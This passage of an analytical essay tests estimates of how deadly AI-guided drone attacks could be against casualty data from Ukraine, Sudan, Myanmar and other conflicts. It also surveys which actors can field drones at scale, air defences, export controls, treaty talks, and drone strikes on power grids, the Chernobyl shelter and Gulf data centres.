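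Their argument about production is now out of date. They cited a 2019 forecast by Janes that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, and took it as a sign that a catastrophic number would be hard to obtain. Russia now launches more than that in a typical two weeks. They added that the civilian industry, which sold about five million drones in 2020, could make such attacks feasible if it produced only weapons. Ukraine alone expected to produce over 7 million FPV drones in 2026. At Aguirre's rate of one death for every two drones, 2 million would be enough to kill a million people.

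Factory capacity is therefore a weaker limit than it seemed in 2023, at least for a state at war. Other parts of the argument still hold. Maas and colleagues point out that if each drone carried a more destructive weapon, the supply of those weapons would become the limit. They think a terrorist group could hardly prepare a global-scale attack unnoticed. They also cite Alexey Turchin, who suggested that drones would have to cost less than $1 each for fleets of that size to be viable. Even Kallenborn, whom they quote, compares swarms to the bombs used on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but thinks swarms are unlikely to match most larger nuclear weapons.

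### Deaths per drone in Ukraine

Aguirre's estimate implies 0.5 deaths per drone launched. For comparison, Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 54,538 Russian launches in 2025 and 47,275 interceptions. He lists the remaining 7,263 drones, 13.3 percent of launches, as hits.

Some of them hit nothing. In June 2026, Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, counted 571 drones that evaded interception but only 485 objects struck.

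Missiles and long-range drones together killed 682 civilians in Ukraine in 2025, according to the United Nations in Ukraine. Even if drones caused all those deaths, the rate was 682 / 54,538, or about 0.0125 deaths per drone, which is one death for every 80 drones. Aguirre's figure is 40 times that rate.

The table repeats the calculation for two months of 2026. The launch counts come from OBOZ.UA. The July deaths come from Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*, which cites the UN, and the October deaths come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). All the death figures include people killed by missiles.

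| Period | Drones launched | Share that got through | Civilian deaths | Deaths per launch | Deaths per drone that got through | Rise needed to reach 0.5 per launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,538 | 13.3% | 682 | 0.0125 | 0.09 | 40 times |
| July 2026 | 4,515 | 9.8% | 183 | 0.041 | 0.41 | 12 times |
| October 2026 | 6,076 | 12.9% | 177 | 0.029 | 0.23 | 17 times |

Air defence accounted for only part of the gap between Aguirre's estimate and the death rate from drones in Ukraine in 2025. Aguirre assumed that half the drones would succeed, nearly four times the share that got through in Ukraine. He also assumed one death per success, almost eleven times the Ukrainian figure. If Ukraine had intercepted nothing and each drone had been as deadly as those that got through, the rate would have been only 0.09 deaths per drone launched, compared with the 0.5 implied by Aguirre's assumptions.

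In July, deaths per drone that got through came close to Aguirre's 0.5 per launch, but missiles probably explain much of the increase. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) reported that Russia's major strike waves that summer relied heavily on missiles and used significantly fewer drones. Interfax-Ukraine's *Civilian casualty figures in 2026 are approximately 20% higher* (2026) describes a raid in which Russia used 656 drones and 73 missiles. Thirty-three drones and 33 missiles struck their targets, and at least 22 civilians died. These figures don't separate deaths caused by drones from deaths caused by missiles, so dividing total deaths by the number of drones can be badly misleading.

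The official counts also conflict. Ukraine's General Staff reported 6,473 launches and 4,859 drones downed in October, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). Its interception rate is therefore 75 percent, compared with 87 percent in OBOZ.UA's figures. Using the General Staff's launch count lowers the October death rate only slightly, to 0.027 deaths per launch. ABC News says in *Russia downs 4,300 Ukrainian drones in December, setting new record, Moscow claims* that it cannot verify either side's figures and that both may exaggerate their success.

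Ukraine's campaign against Russia gives an even lower rate. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down about 19,000 Ukrainian drones in October 2026, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). The UN mission reported at least 59 deaths in Russia that month, based on statements by Russian authorities that it could not verify. This would be about one death for every 320 drones Russia claimed to have downed, but that total includes drones over Crimea and the surrounding seas. For the first half of the year, Bluewin's *UN* (2026) reports 250 deaths in Russia, also based on public information.

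The gap is starker when measured in cost per death. Choussat says a Shahed costs a five-figure sum in dollars. Anokhin estimates that 59 percent of the drones Russia launched in 2025 were strike drones and the rest decoys. At $10,000 per strike drone, and leaving out the decoys, the campaign cost about $470,000 per civilian death, more than a thousand times Aguirre's $400.

### Single attacks and short-range drones

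The record raid of September 2025 would have killed about 400 people at Aguirre's rate, but the UN reported at least five deaths. The deadliest attack of that year, on the western city of Ternopil in November, killed at least 38 civilians, and a July attack on Kyiv killed 32, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN Human Rights Mission* (2026). The UN attributes both to long-range weapons without separating drones from missiles. Neither attack killed a hundred people, though the campaign as a whole killed many times that number.

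Short-range drones, mostly FPVs, kill civilians a few at a time. Censor.NET's *Civilian casualties in Ukraine rose by 49% in March compared with February* (2026) cites the UN mission on two such attacks. In April 2026 a strike on a market in Nikopol killed five people, and three days later a strike on a city bus killed four. In UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025), Danielle Bell, who heads the mission, said that each drone does less damage than a missile or artillery, but that the scale and frequency of the attacks had made these drones one of the deadliest weapons in Ukraine.

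Civilian deaths from short-range drones rose from 226 in 2024 to 577 in 2025, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026). The drones killed another 418 civilians in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026), and at least 111 in July, the worst month so far. These totals exceed the hundred-death threshold for large-scale harm, but the deaths are spread over thousands of separate flights.

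Calculating how many civilians these drones kill per flight would require a reliable count of flights. If Russia had flown one million in 2025, a figure chosen only for illustration, 577 civilian deaths would be one for about every 1,700 drones. Pilots aim most of them at soldiers, so even an exact rate would be of little help in predicting how many people a deliberate attack on a crowd would kill.

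The table shows how many drones an attacker would need at three rates, if every additional drone killed as many people as the first.

| Deaths | At the 2025 rate | At the July 2026 rate | At Aguirre's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,000 | 2,500 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 8 million | 2.5 million | 200,000 |
| 1 million | 80 million | 25 million | 2 million |

Russia launched 8,150 drones in May 2026, enough to kill about a hundred people at the lowest rate of deaths per drone. At that rate and the 2025 pace of launches, killing a million people would take more than 1,400 years. Producing more drones could shorten that time, but the strongest claims hold only if each drone also becomes far deadlier than those used in Ukraine.

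### Why the rate could be too low or too high

Russia's attacks often had targets other than people. Anokhin says four mass attacks in December 2025 focused mainly on energy infrastructure, and that Russia uses drones partly to exhaust air defences before its missiles arrive. An attacker who wanted only to kill civilians would choose different targets. Excluding decoys raises the 2025 rate to 0.021 deaths per strike drone, which still leaves a difference of about a factor of 24.

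The UN figures also exclude soldiers. Choussat says that drones cause 80 percent of casualties in the war, so a count of civilians misses most of the people drones kill and injure. The mission counts only civilian deaths it has verified, and it has little access to occupied territory.

Warnings and shelter save many others. Sirens sounded for most of the night during the raid with 656 drones, and Bell said that people had taken shelter. The same attack would probably kill more people in a city without sirens, practice or basements open at night. People living in tents may be in even greater danger. Humanity & Inclusion, a charity, counted 303 drone strikes on camps for displaced people in the Palestinian Territory in 2025, up from 64 the year before.

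Other features of the war make the rate too high to apply to small autonomous drones. The death toll includes people killed by missiles. A Shahed is also much larger than the drones in *Slaughterbots* and can wreck several flats, while a drone small enough to make by the hundred thousand would seldom kill more than one or two people. Russia also has factories, experienced crews and years of practice against the same defences.

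These corrections don't cancel out neatly. An attack on an undefended crowd could raise the rate several times over, perhaps much more, and none of the campaigns in these figures included one. Because the rate comes from cities that expect attacks every night, it can't rule out a very deadly first attack on a city that isn't expecting one.

### Whether cities can defend themselves

Ukraine defends its cities with jammers, guns, missiles, aircraft and, increasingly, interceptor drones, which are small drones that chase and destroy other drones. Texty's *A war of drones* (2026) reports that interceptor drones flew nearly 55 percent more combat sorties in March 2026 than in February, and had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Ukraine stopped 94 percent of Russia's long-range drones in May, by OBOZ.UA's count.

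Russia then turned to faster, jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, Texty found, and by August Ukraine's overall interception rate had fallen to 86 percent. The share of drones getting through had more than doubled, from 6 to 14 percent. In October, according to the General Staff, Ukraine stopped 89 percent of conventional drones but only 66 percent of jet-powered ones.

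Ukraine's interception rates had partly recovered by late November. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* gives rates of 77.4 percent for jet-powered drones and 91 percent for other drones. Jet-powered drones made up nearly 60 percent of that week's launches, which kept the overall rate down to 83 percent.

Larger raids have not usually overwhelmed these defences. Anokhin found that attacks with 100 to 200 drones in a day sometimes had hit rates of 40 to 50 percent, while in some of the biggest the rate fell to about 5 percent. On 26 and 27 December 2025, Russia launched 519 drones and 25 got through. Big raids contain more decoys and often fly deeper into Ukraine, so their size may not be the reason for the lower hit rate. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) suggests that Russia cut back on nights with more than 400 drones because they had not been more successful.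 Anokhin still considers the constant use of many drones the main threat, because it drains Ukraine's stock of interceptors.

Because some interceptors miss, one that costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p* costs *c*/*p* per successful interception on average. In a hypothetical example, a $1 million missile that works 80% of the time costs $1.25 million per success, and a $3,000 interceptor drone that works 30% of the time costs $10,000. That $10,000 is a third of the price of a $30,000 Shahed but 20 times the price of a $500 FPV. Stopping Aguirre's 200,000 drones at $10,000 each would cost $2 billion, fifty times what the attacker paid.

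A government would gladly pay $10,000 to save a life, so whether a single interception is worthwhile doesn't depend on the price of the attacking drone. That price matters when supplies run short. Choussat says the United States has spent millions of dollars to intercept Shaheds over the Strait of Hormuz, and a country that defends itself at that price could run out of missiles before its enemy runs out of drones.

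Choussat doubts that any existing defence could protect a whole city from small autonomous drones. He is right that radio jamming does nothing to a drone that needs no signal. Official interception rates combine drones shot down with drones stopped electronically, so they don't show how much Ukraine still relies on jamming. His doubts about interceptors also have some support, because most of the success in Ukraine has been against large drones on long flights. Small drones are harder to see on radar, and buildings can hide them.

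Nets now cover roads and parts of some towns near the Ukrainian front. Deaths from short-range drones have still risen, but flights may have risen faster, so deaths alone are not a measure of how well nets work. Choussat objects that nets leave gaps and that a city has to put them up before an attack. He has more hope for directed-energy weapons, which use a beam or pulse to disable electronics or burn their target. But he argues that these also lose much of their effect in a city, because walls block the pulse. He gives no measured success rate for either defence.

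His argument is weaker where it assumes the attackers will succeed. Small drones with half an hour of battery have to be launched close to their victims, so air defences or police have a chance to stop whatever carries them there. Walls that block a pulse also protect the people behind them. Defenders also adapt, as Ukraine did twice in 2026. The evidence from Kyiv, the country's best-defended city, is mixed. Rannou (2026), in *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv*, reports that more than 630 drones reached the airspace over the city between 1 August and 20 October, twice as many as a year earlier. In October the UN mission counted 25 civilians killed there by weapons of all kinds.

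Choussat expects most deaths in a drone attack on a city to come after the first strike, when people are too afraid to go out for food or medical care and rescuers cannot reach them. Something like this already happens near the front, where Bell said short-range drones had made many areas effectively uninhabitable. Bluewin reports that farmers in one district harvest three to five hectares a day, down from 30, because they fear drones. But Russian crews work within range of these places and send new drones every day. An attacker far from a city would also have to keep replacing its drones, or build ones that stay dangerous for weeks while soldiers and police clear the streets.

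## Who can obtain drones in large numbers

Killing a hundred civilians would take about 200 drones at Aguirre's rate and 8,000 at Ukraine's 2025 rate. A few armed groups have come close to 200, but only governments at war are known to launch thousands of long-range drones a month. An attacker may lack money, components or skilled people, have to work in secret, or fear retaliation. Of these constraints, AI mainly eases the shortage of skilled people.

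### Major states

Russia and Ukraine have factories, arms budgets and armies, and can make drones openly. Other governments are building up stocks too. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that states produce and export these missiles and drones at much higher rates than before, partly to refill or expand their arsenals.

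A state at war has more trouble finding skilled people than money. Terminal guidance eases this shortage by cutting a pilot's training to a day or less, and drones that find their own targets need fewer pilots. The threat of retaliation is a more lasting limit on states, because an enemy can strike their cities and factories in return, and better guidance software does not protect those.

### Smaller states and proxies

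Myanmar's military, which seized power in 2021, built a drone force with little money. *The war from the sky* (2025), by ACLED, an organisation that counts violent events worldwide, describes how the military was short of soldiers and of foreign currency for jet fuel, so it used drones as a cheap addition to its aircraft. Its leader reportedly ordered thousands of drone parts after visiting Chinese manufacturers in late 2023, and the military set up a dedicated drone unit after China and Russia agreed to help with training. By May 2025 it had carried out more than 570 drone strikes, which killed at least 191 people, 158 of them civilians.

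An armed group with a state sponsor can skip some of this work, because the sponsor makes up for the factories and engineers the group lacks. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) reports that Hezbollah, in Lebanon, flew Iranian-made drones over Israel as early as 2004. Iran also gave technical help to the Houthis in Yemen, whose long-range drones surpass anything Islamic State had. But a sponsor can cut off supplies, and it may restrain the group if it expects the victim to strike back at the sponsor.

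Sudan's civil war has produced some of the worst recent figures for drone strikes. The army and its paramilitary rival, the Rapid Support Forces, launched at least 198 drone strikes in January and February 2026, according to ACLED data in Sky News' *Sudan shows how the nature of war is changing* (2026). At least 52 of them involved civilian casualties, and those strikes killed 478 people, about nine per strike. One recorded strike may involve several drones, so the number killed per drone may be lower. The two-month total is almost five times the hundred-death threshold. The data don't separate the army's strikes from its rival's.

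Choussat expects weaker states to want autonomous drones as a deterrent. AI could reduce the work of training pilots, but these states would still depend on foreign suppliers for parts.

### The record of armed groups and cartels

ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) reports that 469 non-state armed groups used drones in an attack at least once in the five years to the end of 2025. Fifty-eight of them did so for the first time in 2025, and non-state groups operated drones in at least 17 countries. These totals count a group that attacked once the same as one that attacked hundreds of times.

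Regional counts give a better idea of volume. The best recent count for the Sahel and the Lake Chad region is in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026). The best for Mexico is by NCITE, a terrorism research centre in Nebraska, and appears in *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). For Colombia, the Guardian reports figures from both ACLED and the defence ministry.

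| Place | Period | Drone attacks by non-state groups |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | December 2021 to mid-2025 | More than 2,100 |
| Sahel and Lake Chad region | September 2023 to July 2026 | 245 |
| Mexico | 2021 to 2025 | 221 |
| Colombia | 2025 | 149 (ACLED) or 333 (defence ministry) |

Counts of drone attacks in Colombia vary widely by source. For 2024 and 2025 together, ACLED records 187 attacks, the ministry 394, and a summary on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, 77. Such gaps arise partly because ACLED counts several strikes on the same place on the same day as one event and classifies strikes during a firefight as battles. All three sources report that armed groups in Colombia have taken up drones, and the two that give yearly figures show a steep rise. For Africa, ADF, a magazine on African security, reports nearly 60 attacks in 2025, almost triple the number the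 year before.

Estimates of where the attacks happen also conflict. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) places more than 90 percent of non-state drone attacks in the Middle East and North Africa. But NCITE (2026) attributes roughly 13 percent of drone attacks by US-designated terrorist organisations to Mexican cartels, so the two shares must be based on different sets of attacks. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, an academic study, counted 1,122 attacks worldwide between 2006 and 2023. ACLED's figure for Myanmar's resistance groups is nearly twice that, which suggests many totals leave those groups out or miss most of their attacks.

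Drone attacks have killed few people per attack where anyone has counted the deaths. In Mexico, 27 of the 221 drone attacks were fatal. They killed 77 people, an average of 0.35 across all 221. The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026 Briefing* (2026) reports that terrorist attacks of every kind killed 5,582 people in 2,944 incidents in 2025, or 1.9 per attack. The two datasets define an attack differently, and a few massacres raise the worldwide average, but Mexico's drone attacks haven't been unusually deadly.

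Many groups use drones to support fighters on the ground. In October 2025, Islamic State West Africa Province attacked four Nigerian positions at once with armed drones and ground forces, killing five soldiers and losing 50 of its own fighters, according to ADF's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026). In the Sahel, 69 percent of the recorded drone incidents were strikes on fixed sites such as bases and militia camps. Most drone attacks in Colombia hit police, army patrols and rival groups. The low death tolls from these attacks are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if one of these groups sent all its drones against a crowd.

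### Individuals and small cells

Paterson and Khalil list several recent plots in countries at peace, all of which involved one drone or a handful. In 2024 American authorities stopped a teenager who planned to attack a Pride parade in Phoenix with an armed drone, and a man who planned to attack a power station in Nashville. Belgian authorities foiled a plot against elected officials in October 2025, and Australian police arrested seven people the next month.

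Paterson and Khalil think domestic extremists face greater obstacles than armies and won't be able to match battlefield drones. The Jamestown Foundation's *Persistent Threat of Drone Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* adds that commercial drones can carry only small loads, although even a weak attack could cause panic. In a peaceful country, police can also arrest people while they are still preparing an attack, whereas a group that controls territory can train and test in the open.

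### How often AI guided the drones

There is no reliable count of non-state attacks with AI-guided drones, and there appear to be few or no well-documented cases. The regional tallies record where each attack happened and who was responsible, but not how the drone was guided. *On the Horizon*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, treats AI-assisted targeting as something extremists might add to their drones in the future.

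The most ambitious recent attack in the Sahel took place in March 2026, when the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. Lyammouri and Milnes point out that the attack doesn't meet the definitions of a swarm used by NATO or the US Department of Homeland Security, which require autonomous drones that communicate in flight. Many reports still called it a swarm, so it is easy to mistake for an AI attack. The FLA has released footage in which operators adjust a lock on a moving target. The operators may have used tracking software, but Lyammouri and Milnes treat the footage as a sign of their skill.

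Terrorists use AI more often to help with planning. WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI served as an "operational assistant". Those totals don't show how many of the cases involved drones, or whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI.

Armed groups could adopt guidance software quickly once it is easy to get. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes terrorists as capable adopters of existing technology rather than pioneers. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the time one armed group in the Sahel takes to copy another's drone capability has fallen to as little as two months.

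### Which limits AI removes

The table gives rough ratings of how strongly each limit restrains each kind of actor.

| Limit | Major state | Smaller state or proxy | Armed group, cartel or individual | Does AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Weak | Moderate, unless a sponsor pays | Weak for a rich cartel, strong for an individual | Hardly |
| Components | Weak | Strong if suppliers abroad refuse | Strong beyond small numbers | No |
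| Skilled people | Moderate | Strong without foreign trainers | Strong | Partly |
| Secrecy | Weak | Moderate | Strong outside territory the group controls | Partly, by shrinking crews |
| Retaliation | Strong | Strong | Strong for a cartel with profits to lose, weak for someone ready to die | No |

Fear of retaliation seems to restrain the cartels. The report summarised by WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water utilities, found no known case of a cartel using drones to attack inside the United States. According to the report, cartels would probably avoid provoking American law enforcement.

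Suppose a secret group wants to fly 100 FPV drones at once. With at least three people for each drone, it needs at least 300 people. If software flew the drones and chose the targets, a team of three might launch 20 of them, and 15 people would be enough. If each member independently had a 1 percent chance of exposing the plot, the chance that nobody would expose it is about 5 percent for a group of 300 (0.99³⁰⁰) and about 86 percent for a group of 15 (0.99¹⁵).

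So autonomy could matter a great deal to a group that has to hide. But the small group still needs 100 drones, and buying, storing and testing them could also expose it. If those steps alone had a 50 percent chance of exposing the group, its chance of staying undetected would fall from 86 percent to 43 percent. Testing also takes time and uses up drones. Resistance groups in Myanmar spent nearly a year preparing an attack with 24 drones on military sites in Meiktila, and lost a dozen in trials and in the attack.

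Lyammouri and Milnes conclude from their modelling that a shortage of drones, rather than a lack of capability, probably keeps armed groups in the Sahel from doing more damage. The region's most active group, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM, increasingly favours drones it can reuse after an attack. A guidance module would make each drone more likely to hit its target but would not increase the number of drones available.

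The opposing argument is that groups in the Sahel have had little reason to want autonomy because they face almost no defences. Counter-drone systems engaged the attackers in only ten of the 245 incidents. Against a better-defended opponent, a group might gain more from guidance that survives jamming than from extra drones.

### Civilian supply chains

Most parts in a small attack drone also have civilian uses. Crop sprayers need motors and batteries, filmmakers' drones need stabilised cameras, and warehouse robots need chips that can recognise objects. The Russian V2U and Molniya drones described earlier carried commercial Nvidia computers. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists commercial components and freely shared technical knowledge among the reasons drones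 spread so fast in Myanmar.

A seller usually can't tell from a motor whether the buyer will spray rice or attack a checkpoint. A ban strict enough to stop every armed group would also stop farmers, surveyors and rescue teams. The 8,000 drones in the earlier calculation are less than 0.2 percent of the roughly five million civilian drones sold in 2020. A single order that large would be conspicuous, but banning one product would barely reduce the world's supply.

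Cartels treat drones as commodities, so shooting one down does little to stop the next attack (Small Wars Journal, 2026). NCITE is therefore trying to find where cartels depend on commercial markets, shipping and technical specialists. The specialists who maintain the fleet may be a better target than the drones, since they are harder to replace.

### Whether drones favour the weak

Drones are often said to favour weak actors because they give poorly funded forces some of the power of an air force. Myanmar is the best test of this claim because both sides used drones heavily and the weaker side did so first. In late 2023 resistance groups used large numbers of drones in an offensive that captured much of northern Shan state. Some military posts fell with little or no ground fighting.

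The military then caught up by buying parts abroad, copying the resistance's designs and putting stronger jammers in almost all its major bases. One small resistance group in the Sagaing region went back to ground fighting after losing seven drones to jamming. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) recorded 15 drone strikes in two weeks of February 2026, 13 of them by the military. Horsey, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, judges that the resistance's advantage has shrunk but not disappeared. Self-guided drones might restore some of it.

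The gap in scale between armed groups and states is much wider. The FLA used about 25 drones in its attack on Gao, and Hamas used more than 100 during its day-long assault on Israel in October 2023. Russia launched 810 at Ukraine in one night. According to Goxho (2026), Ukraine faces at least 100 drone strikes a day. At that rate, it experiences as many strikes in three days as there were recorded drone incidents in the Sahel and Lake Chad region in almost three years.

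Some armed groups make their own drones. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian group that led the overthrow of President Bashar al-Assad in 2024, had drone factories and governed territory where it could run workshops and train crews. Holding territory and having a steady supplier therefore seem to matter more than being recognised as a state. Drones have helped weak forces raid and sometimes defeat stronger ones, but every sustained campaign with thousands of long-range drones has so far relied on state industry.

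### What restrictions can reach

Export controls can hurt a buyer who has few other suppliers. In September 2024 Myanmar's military government asked China to stop drone parts from reaching the resistance. An expert interviewed for ACLED's study said the price resistance groups paid for a farm drone rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to around $6,250 by 2025. China's closure of some border crossings forced the groups onto more expensive routes. Inflation and a falling currency also raised prices, so the export restrictions explain only part of the increase.

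The same measure affects a major state much less. Choussat argues that sanctions on Russia failed to deny it chips because ordinary consumer goods contain the same ones. The Nvidia computers in Russian drones are consistent with that. Export controls may therefore hinder the weaker side in a war most, and that isn't always the side that kills more civilians. They also work better on hardware than on AI, because customs officers can stop a crate of motors, but people can send guidance software abroad as a file.

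Registration links a drone to an owner, and remote identification makes the drone broadcast its identity and location. Both help police deal with careless hobbyists and trace ordinary drones after an incident. They help less against people who deliberately break the rules or build their own drones. The United States requires remote identification, but Paterson and Khalil report roughly 350 drone intrusions at about 100 American military installations in 2024, and investigators could not identify the operators.

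Geofencing, software that keeps a drone out of forbidden areas, depends on the manufacturer's cooperation. DJI, the Chinese company with about 70 percent of the consumer market, announced in November 2025 that it would replace its hard limits worldwide with warnings that pilots can ignore. A month later the US Federal Communications Commission put DJI on a list that bars the sale of its new products in the United States. The ban doesn't apply in other countries or to drones Americans already own. It might also leave American police and rescue services, which rely heavily on DJI, with fewer drones.

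A treaty on autonomous weapons would regulate what states build and use. The November 2026 conference in Geneva ended with the two-year mandate described earlier. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. About 100 countries wanted such rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so one objection can stop an agreement.

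Government experts will recommend whether the new instrument should be binding, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding one was still possible, Anews reported. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, but such broad support matters little in a forum where any one member can block a decision.

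Armed groups can't join the convention, so a treaty would affect them mostly through the governments that arm them or license exports. The treaty's reach would also depend on how it defines an autonomous weapon. A drone whose pilot marks the target would probably fall outside the strictest rules, even if software steers the final approach.

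## Infrastructure damage, escalation and war with fewer soldiers

The death rates calculated earlier count only people killed directly by the weapons. A drone that hits a substation may kill nobody, but the blackout can endanger people many kilometres away. Drones could also help start or widen a war in which other weapons cause most of the deaths. If drones replace enough soldiers, leaders may find it easier to go to war, or to seize power at home, because fewer people have to risk their lives or agree to take part.

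### Power supplies and the Chernobyl shelter

In December 2022 Russian drones hit two energy facilities in the Odesa region of southern Ukraine. Ukraine's military said it had shot down 10 of the 15 drones sent against Odesa and neighbouring Mykolaiv. President Volodymyr Zelensky said more than 1.5 million people lost power, which is at least 300,000 for each drone that got through. Regional officials expected to reconnect homes within days but warned that full repairs could take two to three months. Earlier attacks, many of them with missiles, had already weakened the grid, so five drones might do much less damage to an intact grid.

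The number of deaths from a blackout depends on how many people lose power (*P*), for how long in years (*t*), the normal yearly death rate (*m*) and the fraction by which the blackout raises that rate (*r*):

extra deaths = *P* × *t* × *m* × *r*

Suppose a blackout leaves a million people without power for a month and raises their death rate by 10 percent. If 1 percent of them would normally die each year, about 83 more people would die during that month, and a second month would take the total past the hundred-death threshold. On the same assumptions, a million extra deaths would require a billion people to go without power for a year. The 10 percent increase is invented, and the true figure would depend on the weather and on whether hospitals and water pumps kept running.

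Repairs shorten a blackout, and spare capacity, such as hospital generators and alternative routes for electricity, reduces the number of people affected. Repairs help much more after a single raid than during a long campaign. If an attacker disables two substations a week and each takes six weeks to fix, about 12 will be out of action at any time. Halving the repair time would reduce that to six. An armed group with a few dozen drones could disrupt power for about a week, but keeping a country short of power all winter takes a supply of drones that so far only states have had.

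Damage to a nuclear site could also release radiation that spreads far beyond the site. On 14 February 2025 a drone pierced the steel arch over the remains of the Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reported no rise in radiation outside. Fires smouldered in the arch's insulation for about three weeks, and crews had to cut more holes to put them out. In December the IAEA said the arch could no longer confine radioactive material, although its load-bearing frame had no permanent damage.

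One drone therefore disabled the main function of a structure designed to last a century, and ten months later engineers had not restored it. But the damage caused no known radiation deaths. An older concrete shelter still stands under the arch, and the material inside has been losing radioactivity for almost forty years. The attack is good evidence that drones can cause expensive, lasting damage at a nuclear site, but only weak evidence that they can cause a nuclear disaster.

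### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel bombed several Iranian cities. The next day Iran sent drones against American-owned data centres in the Gulf. They struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to banks, companies and governments. Another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used on the fires caused further damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

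After drone strikes damaged its data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, AWS first estimated that restoring power and connections would take at least a day (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026). More than six months later, a facility in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*). In September, AWS said it could not restart several of the damaged sites (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Some customers permanently lost data (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*), so drones may not explain all of the outages and data loss.

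The disruption stayed mostly within the region. Earlier AWS software faults had disrupted services around the world, according to AP. AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, far enough apart that a fire or flood should affect only one. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that losing a single data centre would matter little, but that losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity for all the work.

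*Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026) reports that Iran's drones struck two of the three AWS zones in the UAE. Suppose three equal zones each use a share *u* of their capacity. If one fails, the other two can take over its work as long as *u* is no more than two thirds. If two fail, the last zone can cope only if *u* is no more than one third, which would mean leaving at least two thirds of capacity idle on an ordinary day. The distance between zones protects against one accident disabling two of them, but an attacker can deliberately strike both.

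Customers who could move their work abroad had a better fallback. Tom's Hardware reports that most have re-established their services elsewhere, and Hindustan Times reports that the UAE let some organisations move data out of the country despite its strict rules. Several large banks had outages at the time of the strikes. The National could not establish whether the damage at AWS was the cause, but Hindustan Times later listed banking apps among the services that failed.

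The damage may affect investment even after it is repaired. The UAE plans a data-centre complex that would use 5 gigawatts of power. Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, which implies a total cost of at least $250 billion. It also reports that OpenAI, the intended first tenant, had still not signed a lease, and that officials had discussed putting data centres underground.

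AI probably matters less in attacks like these than in attacks on people or vehicles. A data centre doesn't move, so a drone doesn't need software to search for it. AI could help the drone navigate despite jamming, but the damage depends more on how many drones the attacker has and how good the air defences are.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked air bases across Russia, two of them over 1,000 miles from Ukraine, and destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukrainian officials said they had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025) reports that American officials counted about 20 hit and 10 or 11 destroyed. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*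 (Liang, 2025) puts the likely losses at seven Tu-95MS bombers, four smaller Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane.

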